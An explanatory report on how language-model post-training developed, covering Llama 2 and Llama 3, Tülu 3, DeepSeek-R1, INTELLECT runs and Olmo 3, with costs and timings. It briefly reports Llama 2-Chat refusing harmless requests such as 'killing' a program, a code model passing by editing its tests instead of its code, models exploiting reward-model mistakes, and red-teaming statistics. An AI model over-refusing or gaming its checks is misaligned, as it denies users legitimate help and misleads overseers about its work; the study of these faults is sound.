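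More than 350 people took part in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They repeated these exercises over several months as new versions appeared. At first, a tester needed about 33 minutes to find a prompt that made the seven-billion-parameter model misbehave. After several rounds, this took more than two hours. On average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise failed on each new candidate.

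Meta delayed the release of the 34-billion-parameter model because, according to the paper, it hadn't had enough time for red teaming. Scialom said in Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that this model had done worse on safety than the others. The team didn't know whether the problem was in the model or the evaluation, and he didn't want to spend up to three more weeks finding out while the other sizes were ready.

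### Faults during the project

V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems, which the researchers noticed by reading its output. They had trained it only on answers sampled from V2. A model can lose a skill when its new training data contains too few good examples of that skill, a problem known as forgetting.

For later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier models, including V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues report that this solved the problem, though they give no figures. The fix used answers the team already had, so it needed no new human comparisons. It still had to wait for another version of the model, which at the project's average pace meant almost three weeks. Going back to V2 would have been quicker but would have lost the other improvements in V3.

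Early versions also soon stopped following instructions meant to last a whole conversation, such as to play a certain character. In a test with human evaluators, the model still followed such instructions at the second turn, but only 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth.

The team corrected this after V3 with artificial conversations. It attached the instruction to every user message and had the latest chat model answer. It then removed the instruction from all messages except the first and fine-tuned the model on the result. In the same test, the corrected model followed the instruction every time through the twentieth turn. The test covered only hobbies and public figures, so it doesn't show whether other kinds of instruction would last as well.

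Meta released Llama 2-Chat knowing that adding safety data had made the model refuse more harmless requests, especially those containing words such as "bomb". The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to sound dangerous.

One of the two main complaints Scialom heard after the release was that the model was too cautious. For instance, it might refuse to help someone "kill" a computer program because killing is wrong. He said that removing Meta's standard instructions to the model helped, and users could do this themselves without retraining. He had preferred a first release that was too cautious, and expected to relax the restrictions later if necessary.

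## Six rounds for Llama 3 and the turn to model-written feedback, 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, a year after Llama 2. Its largest model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which calls the models Llama 3, describes the post-training. People compared answers in each of six rounds, as they had in Llama 2's weekly batches, but models wrote most of the training data. That year, NVIDIA and Ai2 used models to produce preference data as well.

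### One round of Llama 3

Each round started with new comparisons, which labellers made much as they had for Llama 2. They compared answers from several of the previous round's models, which had been trained on different data or with different methods, so one might be stronger at code than another. Labellers could also improve the answer they had picked by editing it or telling the model what to change, so some prompts had three ranked answers.

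Meta next trained a reward model on the comparisons. It trained this model from the pretrained model, unlike in the classic recipe, so this step didn't have to wait for SFT.

For rejection sampling, the best chat model available, usually from the previous round, generated 10 to 30 answers to each of the labellers' prompts, and the reward model selected one. Better memory management more than doubled the speed of this step. Meta then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. This fine-tuning took 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models.

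DPO came last in each round. Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, and did this at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages. The best models from each round then generated answers for labellers to compare in the next one.

As with Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far. For DPO, it used mainly the latest batches, whose answers were closest to what the current model would write, so each round still had to wait for new comparisons.

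Meta discarded pairs that labellers had rated as close, both when training the reward model and when running DPO. During the Llama 2 project, close pairs had become more common as the model improved. If that happened again with Llama 3, a growing share of the labellers' time went into comparisons that Meta didn't use.

Meta could address some faults without collecting new comparisons. In the early rounds, the training data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, and too many answers that began with an apology. Meta wrote rules to remove or change such examples and limited the share containing phrases like "I'm sorry". Such rules can be quick to write, but they affect the model only after the next training run.

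The simple loop also made the work easier to divide. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, quotes a member of the Llama 3 team as saying that people could work separately on code or mathematics and feed their data into the same loop. For code, Meta trained a specialist model, which helped collect better human comparisons and wrote answers for rejection sampling.

Meta doesn't give dates or durations for the six rounds. It released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, about three months before Llama 3.1. If all six rounds took place between those releases, they would have averaged about two weeks each, but some may well have started earlier.

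Lambert suspects that developers work in rounds largely for practical reasons. Labelling companies deliver comparisons in batches, and a small training run after each batch shows whether the project is on track before all the data arrives.

### Why Meta used DPO instead of PPO

PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, whereas DPO uses pairs that already exist. For each pair, DPO reduces this error:

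error = −log σ(β × (shift for chosen answer − shift for rejected answer))

The shift for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting model. The error falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. As in reinforcement learning, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

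Meta tried PPO as well. It found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of whether a model follows precise instructions. Meta gives no running times for either method, but Ai2 measured both while developing Tülu 3. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one. Each machine had eight GPUs, so PPO used about 448 GPU-hours and DPO about 32.

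PPO's average score was slightly lower. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought more work might have improved the PPO result. Lambert also argues that DPO is easier to scale, while methods like PPO can ultimately achieve better results. DPO therefore made it easier to run many experiments, but it might not produce the best final model.

In DPO, both answers in a pair contain the same formatting markers, including the one that ends a message, so training made a marker more likely in one answer and less likely in the other. Meta suspected that this caused the model to repeat itself or stop abruptly, and left the markers out of the calculation.

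### Estimates of cost and staffing

Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* gives Lambert's estimates of the total cost of post-training for several models. He worked on Tülu 3, but his figures for Meta's models are an outsider's guesses.

| Model | Estimated cost of post-training | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | about $10–20 million | 1.4 million pairs |
| Llama 3.1 | more than $50 million | similar to Llama 2 |
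| Tülu 3 | more than $1 million | none bought |

Lambert puts Meta's post-training team for Llama 3.1 at about 200 people. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode with him, *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, puts the Tülu 3 team at 10 to 15.

In his earlier article on Interconnects, Lambert guessed that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data alone for the final Llama 3.1 model. Latent Space put the preference data for Llama 2 at roughly $20 million, which would account for all of his estimate of the total cost. These figures are good enough to show that Meta's effort was many times larger than Ai2's, but not to split the spending by stage.

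He also estimates that a comparison costs $5 to $20 from a person and less than one cent from a model. At those prices, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million from people and under $15,000 from a model.

### Models as writers and judges

Anthropic published an early version of the cheaper approach, model-written feedback, in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. A model, instead of people, judges which answer is less harmful, using a written list of principles. According to Lambert, AI feedback became practical for his own work only with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

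NVIDIA used a large amount of synthetic data in place of human preferences for Nemotron-4, its 340-billion-parameter model. Post-training had two rounds of SFT and four rounds of preference training. Lambert wrote that few people considered the model comparable to Llama 3.1. In Meta's own tests, Nemotron-4 scored 85.1 on following precise instructions, close to the 88.6 of Llama 3.1 405B, but only 73.2 on a coding test where Llama scored 89.0. The two companies started from different pretrained models, so these scores don't show that synthetic feedback caused the gap.

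Ai2 used ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of buying human comparisons for Tülu 3, which it released in November 2024. For each prompt, four models each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 took the answer with the highest average as the chosen answer and randomly picked a lower-scoring one as the rejected answer, which produced 354,192 pairs.

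The same 354,192 comparisons would have taken 100 full-time human labellers about three weeks, not counting their training. This assumes two minutes per comparison, roughly the pace of OpenAI's summarising project, for a total of about 11,800 hours.

The larger saving may have been in experiments. Lambert and colleagues had five different models judge the same 10,000 prompts and trained a new model on each set of judgements. They also tried many mixtures of preference data before choosing the final ones. With human labellers, they would have had to order each new set of judgements and wait for it.

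Tülu 3's training data still included some human writing. The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts, and models wrote about 285,000 of them (30%) for the project. Two public datasets written by volunteers and hired experts supplied nearly 17,000 (just under 2%). Most of the rest came from other public datasets, including 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4. Where good answers were missing, GPT-4o usually wrote them.

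Model feedback didn't remove every wait between stages. Ai2 found that DPO worked better when some of the pairs included answers from the newly fine-tuned Tülu model. The team could generate those pairs only after SFT had finished.

### Do model judges pass on their own errors?

A model that judges answers may favour those that contain the mistakes it makes itself. In the missing contract example, a judge that doesn't detect the missing file may choose the fluent summary. Training will then reinforce the fault, and more judgements from the same model won't correct it.

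Meta found indirect evidence for this concern when it trained Llama 3 to write code. The smaller models improved a great deal when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not benefit from its own data and sometimes got worse. The experiment tested examples rather than judgements, but in both cases the model had no outside source of corrections.

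Meta checked the model's code by running it. The model wrote a programming problem, a solution and a set of tests. Programs checked the solution for errors and ran it against the tests. If it failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Meta used this method to produce around a million conversations.

The model could still get a wrong solution through by changing the test instead of the code after a failure, and Meta acknowledged that it couldn't guarantee correct solutions. For writing without a definite right answer, such as an apology to a customer, there is often no test to run.

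Model scoring can also be too strict. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score code samples for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter had removed too many hard problems. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed.

Another response is to combine judges that make different mistakes. Meta's reward model and a Llama model often gave conflicting ratings to the same training examples. Meta kept examples that either model rated highly, because this found more of the good ones in an internal test.

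The choice among strong judges made little difference in Ai2's comparison of five. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as the judge and 56.6 with the weakest judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. However, three of the judges came from OpenAI and two from Meta, and the test would not reveal a mistake that all five shared.

Ai2 also took the prompts from three public preference datasets and had models write new answers and judge them. Training on the new versions gave better results than training on the originals. Since both the answers and the judgements had changed, this doesn't show that the judgements were better.

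Lambert thinks the related worry about "model collapse", in which models get worse by training on model-written data, is overblown. He thinks it happens only in artificial experiments where researchers throw away the original data. That is a fair reply to the fear of general decline, but a specific error can still pass from the judge to the model. A developer correcting a known fault should first check whether the judge has it too, and if so, use people or a checking program instead.

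### What developers still paid people to do

Lambert wrote in a review at the start of 2025 that frontier laboratories continued to buy human data for both training and evaluation. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had sales of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

By 2026, much of this money paid experts to design tasks rather than compare pairs of answers. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes companies that hire people from finance, law or software to write tasks for reinforcement learning. These experts also help write rubrics, lists of criteria for grading answers that no simple program can check. Three of the companies, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each had annualised revenue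 of more than $1 billion.

Mercor recorded 2,517,000 hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. A task has to be realistic and neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and getting this right takes many attempts. Mechanize, another supplier, expects a software engineer to produce only one good task a week. At that rate, 20 engineers would need five weeks to write 100 tasks.

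Models now do part of this work too. Kan and colleagues write that a model can draft most of a rubric when given thousands of screen recordings of people doing similar tasks. A person then reviews the draft and decides how much each criterion should count.

### Tülu 3's final runs and the work behind them

Once Ai2 had settled on a recipe, training took only days. The table shows how long each of the final runs lasted.

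| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6 hours on 32 GPUs | 50 hours on 64 GPUs |
| DPO | 10 hours on 8 GPUs | 19 hours on 64 GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning | 65 hours on 8 GPUs | 60 hours on 48 GPUs |
| Total | 81 hours | 129 hours |

The larger model therefore needed a little over five days. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) used mathematics problems and precise instructions. The smaller model also needed a reward model, which took nine hours to train on eight GPUs. This reward model was then used to initialize part of the PPO system.

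The project as a whole took much longer. In a launch post also called *Tülu 3*, Lambert explains that after Meta published its Llama 3.1 report, the team used Meta's versions of the model as the target to beat. The team released Tülu 3 about four months after that report, and it had already run some experiments on the earlier Llama 3.0.

The team spent part of that time choosing data. It first built separate models for individual skills to see how well each could do alone, then combined their training data. It added datasets where the combined model lagged and removed examples that overlapped with the tests. Removing the overlap lowered scores slightly but made them more trustworthy.

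The team also had to work out why its fine-tuned models were doing worse than models trained in other systems. The cause was largely a widely used library that averaged the training loss incorrectly when it split a batch into parts, so a token in a short answer could count for more than a token in a long one. The researchers changed the calculation to count every token equally, and then had to search again for a good learning rate.

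The team also repeated SFT because results varied by chance. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. Three 50-hour runs would take more than six days if done one after another, which is longer than the final sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average score from 72.6 to about 76, but the 60 hours of reinforcement learning that followed added only 0.1 points. Later stages can also weaken behaviour corrected during SFT. The average safety score fell from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after reinforcement learning.

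Ai2 applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 405B in January 2025. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) gives approximate times for one iteration of reinforcement learning:

- generating answers: 550 seconds
- sending the updated weights to the GPUs that generate answers: 25 seconds
- training: 1,500 seconds

If these steps ran one after another, an iteration took about 35 minutes, with 72% spent on training and 27% on generation. Ai2's software could also generate answers during training, in which case generation would fit within the training time and speeding up generation would save almost no time.

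Ai2 used 240 of its 256 GPUs for training and only 16 for generation. Generation therefore took only about 2% of the GPU time spent on generation and training, even though it took more than a quarter of the combined step times.

The run lasted 46 hours. Engineers had to watch it closely because communication between the GPUs sometimes failed. The cost also limited how many settings they could try. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 59.9 to 67.3. The score was still improving when Ai2 ran out of compute and released the last checkpoint it had saved.

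## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the wait for generated answers, 2025

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was the last stage of Tülu 3's post-training, and it barely changed the 70-billion-parameter model's average score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Much of R1's skill in mathematics and programming came from the same kind of training. Developers no longer needed people to compare answers on such tasks, but the runs lasted days or weeks, and generating answers took up a growing share of the processors.

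### A program in place of the labeller

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 model without SFT. A program rewarded correct answers, comparing the model's final answer with the known one on mathematics problems and running its code against tests on programming problems. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting its working and its answer between the right markers.

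Many of the problems came from exams and competitions, so they already had correct answers. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check whether a proof is correct.

With a checking program, developers also don't have to keep retraining a reward model on new human comparisons, as OpenAI and Meta did. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes during a long run, and because retraining them takes compute and complicates training.

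DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests in the last stage of R1's training, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. With more steps using the reward models, their scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. R1-Zero, by contrast, trained for 10,400 steps on rewards from programs.

For R1, human annotators still rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness reward model. The peer-reviewed version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), argues that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, not large-scale human annotation.

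### One training step

In each training step, R1-Zero took a batch of 32 problems and wrote 16 answers to each, or 512 in all. A program then scored every answer. Running code against tests can be slow, so DeepSeek's system checked answers while doing other work.

GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, next calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

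Suppose four of the 16 answers to a problem are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. PPO usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

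If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the processors spent as long on it as on any other.

Finally, the system sends the updated weights to the processors that generate answers, and the next step can begin. DeepSeek's system worked in phases, clearing each model from GPU memory when its phase ended. To switch phases less often, it generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, one for each successive update.

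Each generation phase was followed by 16 updates, so the 10,400 updates needed 650 phases. The run took about 198 hours, so one phase and its updates took about 18 minutes on average. The model generated about 5.3 million answers, 26 times as many as in Llama 2's longest PPO run.

### The wait for the longest answer

A model writes one token at a time, so an answer of 30,000 tokens takes 30,000 passes through the model, unless the system can guess several tokens ahead. During the training update, the answer is already complete, so the processors can work on all its tokens at once.

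Reasoning models lengthen the wait because their answers grow during training. R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek first limited them to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after 8,200 steps, when answer length and performance both jumped. Over the whole run, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The long answers helped improve the model, so a developer can't simply cut them short to save time.

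In synchronous training, the update starts only after every answer in the batch is complete. Suppose a system writes 16 answers at once, each at 40 tokens a second. Fifteen are 4,000 tokens long and finish after 100 seconds. The last is 32,000 tokens long and takes 800 seconds.

| | 15 short answers | One long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Time to finish | 100 seconds | 800 seconds |
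| Idle time afterwards | 700 seconds each | none |

The system has 16 places for 800 seconds each, or 12,800 seconds in total, and uses 2,300 of them, or 18%. A second set of processors wouldn't shorten the wait, because the long answer would still take 800 seconds. In practice, a processor generates each answer somewhat faster when it has fewer to generate, so the real waste would be smaller.

One remedy is to generate long answers faster. DeepSeek greatly reduced the time for the longest ones by having the model draft several tokens ahead and then check them together. DeepSeek also spread the work more evenly across its processors.

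Choosing suitable problems avoids another kind of waste. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a report from Prime Intellect, describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its rewards barely improved on the unfiltered set, but rose significantly once the team removed problems that the model nearly always failed or solved too easily. For its main runs, the team also kept generating answers until it had a full batch of groups with both good and bad results. This made each update more useful but required more generation.

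### Generating and training at the same time

Asynchronous training removes part of the wait by generating answers and updating the model on separate processors. While one set updates the model, the other keeps generating answers with the previous version. If the update in the invented example takes 200 seconds, a synchronous step takes 1,000 seconds and an overlapped one takes 800. Most of the delay remains because the batch still isn't complete until the long answer is finished.

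INTELLECT-2 needed asynchronous training because its processors were far apart. Contributors around the world generated answers on their own machines for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a central cluster did the updates. In the run with shorter answers, the stages took roughly this long:

- sending the new weights to the contributors: 14 minutes
- collecting enough checked answers after that: 22 minutes
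- updating the model: 22 minutes

These stages would take 58 minutes if run one after another. The training processors were rarely idle, which suggests that a step took little more than the 22 minutes of the update, or about 2.6 times as fast. A company with all its processors in one building would gain less from overlapping the transfer with other work, since sending the weights takes seconds on a fast network. Ai2 needed about 25 seconds for a much larger model.

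In INTELLECT-2, generating answers used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. Jaghouar and colleagues expected the ratio to rise as problems got harder, because a model has to write more answers to a hard problem before it finds a good one.

Prime Intellect trained its next model, which has 106 billion parameters, on a single cluster. To deal with the longest answers, the team used continuous batching, in which the system starts new answers as soon as a group is finished instead of leaving places empty until the end of the batch (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). In the invented example, the 16 places would complete a batch's worth of answers every 144 seconds on average. The 200-second update would then be the slower job, so a step would take 200 seconds instead of 1,000. This comparison slightly favours the asynchronous system, because that system needs separate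 processors for the update.

The team also updated the weights during generation. When a new version of the model was ready, the system paused all unfinished answers, loaded the new weights and resumed each answer at the token where it had stopped, so a long answer could begin with one version and end with a later one.

With these changes, a step with a batch of 4,096 answers of up to 65,536 tokens took about 1,500 seconds, which allows about 57 steps a day. Without the weight updates during generation, a step took more than twice as long, which allows fewer than 29 a day.

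Senghaas and colleagues got the best throughput by using 44 machines for generation and 16 for training. Generation took 73% of the processors, compared with 6% in Ai2's run on Llama 3.1 405B earlier in the year, though the two projects used different models, tasks and software. The 405B run spent most of each step updating the model, whereas Ai2's later Olmo 3 runs left training processors idle while they waited for answers, even with asynchronous software.

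*AReaL* (2025) reports that a similar asynchronous system trained, at best, more than two and a half times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, and that its final models were as good or better.

Checking answers can also delay a training step, particularly for code. The INTELLECT-3 team ran more than 4,000 isolated environments at once to test programs. With standard software for managing these environments, each command could take 2.5 seconds to start, even if the code ran in milliseconds, so the team built its own system. Tasks in which the model uses tools over many turns can take much longer.

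### Learning from an older model's answers

The drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns from answers that a slightly older version generated. Some of these answers contain mistakes the current model no longer makes, and they may lack approaches it has since learned. If the two versions differ too much, training can become unstable.

Jaghouar and colleagues tested the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its rewards rose just as they did in synchronous training, even when it trained on answers generated up to four steps earlier. The result is encouraging, but the test limited the model's context to 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of what the large runs used. The main INTELLECT-2 runs used a delay of two steps.

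INTELLECT-3's training system discarded an answer if more than eight versions of the model had contributed to it. At 1,500 seconds a step, eight updates take about three hours and 20 minutes, so few answers would take long enough to reach the limit.

The team also adjusted how much the model learned from each token:

ratio = token's probability under the current model / its probability when the token was generated

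If a token had a probability of 0.2 when the older model wrote it and now has a probability of 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the token counts one and a half times as much. The system ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5. It ignored the whole answer if any token's ratio was extremely low.

This filter was also important because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can calculate different probabilities from identical weights. Senghaas and colleagues warn that such differences can crash a run several days after it starts unless the developer addresses them. One alternative algorithm they tested with a delay of eight steps collapsed.

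In trial runs for INTELLECT-2, the randomness of the model's answers first fell and then began to rise, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. Larger models were less stable. A model that had already been through reinforcement learning was also harder to train than a similar one that hadn't, which is a concern for developers who want to correct a released model with another round. If a run collapses after several days and has to restart from an earlier checkpoint, a faster system saves little time.

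### Faults that a checking program misses

R1-Zero's rewards were almost entirely for correct answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also poor at following precise instructions, scoring 46.6 on a standard test.

DeepSeek addressed these faults in R1 by training again from the pretrained model. It fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 new examples, and ran reinforcement learning once more. To discourage language mixing, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. In a separate test on a seven-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the coding score.

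The stages also affected one another. Guo and colleagues report scores for each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Following instructions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| After the first fine-tuning | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

The first fine-tuning used little data and substantially improved instruction-following, but it lowered the model's mathematics score by 19 points, and DeepSeek needed further training to recover them. Counting only the time to make the readable examples and fine-tune on them would greatly underestimate how long this correction took. R1 could still mix languages when a user wrote in neither English nor Chinese.

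A checking program can also train a model to write code that gives the right result but runs too slowly. If the tests contain only small inputs, a slow program passes and earns the full reward. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found that a model trained on a dataset with many small tests ran out of time or memory in 28.9% of its attempts at hard problems. With fewer tests but a wider range of input sizes, the figure was 15.8%.

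The researchers found a way to reduce the fault further without more reinforcement learning. They trained one model with loose tests and another with strict tests, from the same starting point, and then moved the strict model further in the same direction:

new weights = strict weights + a × (strict weights − loose weights)

With a = 1, the model's correct programs ran about 14% faster on average. The gain was 30% where the strict model's programs had taken more than a second. Pushing further in this direction produced more wrong answers, and extreme settings produced answers that never finished. The arithmetic is quick, but the developer first needs both models, and each takes a full reinforcement learning run.

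Checkers also sometimes mark correct answers as wrong. The program that checked mathematics answers for INTELLECT-3 did this, so the team had a small model recheck every answer the program rejected.

In the missing contract example, a program can easily check whether a file is attached, but it also has to recognise whether the reply says the file is missing. A search for the words "no file" would miss many good replies and would reward an answer that mentions the missing file and then summarises an imaginary contract. Writing a better checker, or testing a model to do the checking, takes time before the run can start.

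### How long the runs took

MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that reinforcement learning for its reasoning model took three weeks on 512 processors. The table compares this run with those for the DeepSeek and Prime Intellect models and for one of the 32-billion-parameter models in the study of slow programs.

| Training | Processors | Elapsed time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
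| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | about 198 hours | 101,000 |
| R1, training after R1-Zero | 512 H800s | about 80 hours | 41,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | three weeks | about 258,000 (calculated) |
| INTELLECT-3, SFT, reinforcement learning and experiments | 512 H200s | two months | up to about 740,000 (calculated) |
| Zheng and colleagues, one reasoning run | 256 H100s | about 44 hours | about 11,300 (calculated) |

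The calculated figures are based on every processor being in use for the whole period. This probably overstates the total for INTELLECT-3, which used 480 of its 512 processors for reinforcement learning. The rows also cover different amounts of work. INTELLECT-3's two months include both stages of training and several experiments, while the DeepSeek figures leave out earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model.

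DeepSeek had to train R1-Zero before R1, because R1-Zero generated the material for R1's first examples. Training the two models took about 278 hours in total. Creating the fine-tuning data used another 5,000 GPU-hours, or about ten hours on the same 512 GPUs, so the full sequence took at least 12 days of computing. DeepSeek's report gives no durations for the human checks, the choice of data or the evaluation.

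Zheng and colleagues repeated their training with six sets of tests, from loose to strict. Six versions of the 44-hour run would take 11 days on one cluster of 256 processors, or under two days on six such clusters.

The number of training steps is an even poorer guide to time. R1-Zero's steps each used 512 answers and took about 69 seconds on average, including generation. INTELLECT-3's steps used eight times as many answers and took about 1,500 seconds.

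### From 0.2% to more than 10% of pretraining

DeepSeek's models show how quickly post-training grew. DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, according to the company's report as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts the training at 55 days on 2,048 H800s, which is nearly the same total.

| Model | Post-training compute | Compared with |
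|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% | V3's full training |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3% | V3's full training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | more than 10% | its pretraining cost |

The figure for R1 includes R1-Zero and data creation. DeepSeek reported the V3.2 figure itself and gave no breakdown, so it doesn't show how much went to reinforcement learning or experiments. For comparison, InstructGPT's two fine-tuning runs in 2022 used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3.

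V3's post-training would have taken under three hours on its 2,048 processors. A tenth of V3's total, or 279,000 GPU-hours, would take almost six days on the same processors, or nearly 23 days on 512, the number used for R1. By the end of 2025, the final training could therefore take as long as several weeks of Llama 2's human labelling, although a company with more processors available could finish sooner.

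### How far more compute shortens a run

Adding processors can increase the number of tokens generated at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a single long answer. The INTELLECT-3 paper reports that standard software soon stopped getting faster as machines were added. Once each machine worked independently, the number of tokens they generated rose in proportion to the number of machines.

The updates must also run one after another, since each starts from the weights the last one produced. At INTELLECT-3's pace, 500 updates would take nearly nine days. A developer with twice as many processors could double the number of answers in each update, but this would halve the training time only if the model then needed half as many updates, which isn't guaranteed.

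Khatri, Madaan and colleagues looked at what a developer gets for more compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They found that a model's score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

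C is the compute used so far, M is the compute needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and gets halfway between them after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. On 500 GPUs, the run would go as follows.

| GPU-hours | Elapsed time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 45.0% |
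| 20,000 | 40 hours | 50.0% |
| 40,000 | 80 hours | 54.0% |
| 80,000 | 160 hours | 56.7% |

The model gains 15 points in the first 20 hours and less than three in the last 80. No amount of further training with the same recipe would take it past 60%.

Khatri and colleagues found that many choices, such as how to average the training error or in what order to present the problems, mainly affect how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling. Other choices change the ceiling, so a recipe that looks better after one day may end up worse after ten. For stable recipes, the team could predict a run's later results from its early part, and they confirmed this on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Such a run would take more than eight days on 512 GPUs, so a developer who recognises a weak recipe on the first or second day saves most of a week.

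The curve also means that no particular point marks the end of training. Senghaas and colleagues released INTELLECT-3 while its rewards and test scores were still rising, as Ai2 had done with its largest Tülu 3 model. The length of a run depends partly on the budget and the planned release date. A much shorter run may be enough for a developer who only wants to remove one fault. However, Khatri and colleagues measured scores on problems with checkable answers, and a fault in behaviour may not follow the same curve.

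## Where the time and compute went in Olmo 3, 2025 to 2026

Most developers who reported reinforcement learning runs in 2025 said how long they took but little about the work around them. Ai2 published much more about Olmo 3, a family of open language models with seven billion or 32 billion parameters. Each size has a Think version, which is a reasoning model, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ettinger and colleagues give a calendar for the larger Think model, which shows that post-training took about nine days. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours for the whole family, including experiments and failed runs. By its count, the final runs used only about 8% of post-training compute.

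### The nine days

About 56 days passed between the start of pretraining and the evaluation of the finished Think model. Ai2 had a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs for Olmo 3 alone.

| Stage | Elapsed time |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, including later stages on selected data and long documents | about 47 days |
| SFT | about 2 days |
| DPO | about 2 days (calculated) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 5 days |

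Ettinger and colleagues give no exact figure for DPO, so the table shows what remains of the nine days after the other two stages.

The team didn't know which learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) would suit the model, so it ran SFT with four different rates at the same time, using 256 GPUs for each run. This took 36 hours, whereas running them one after another would have taken six days. The team then spent about 12 hours, or about a quarter of the SFT stage, evaluating the results, merging two of the models and confirming the choice.

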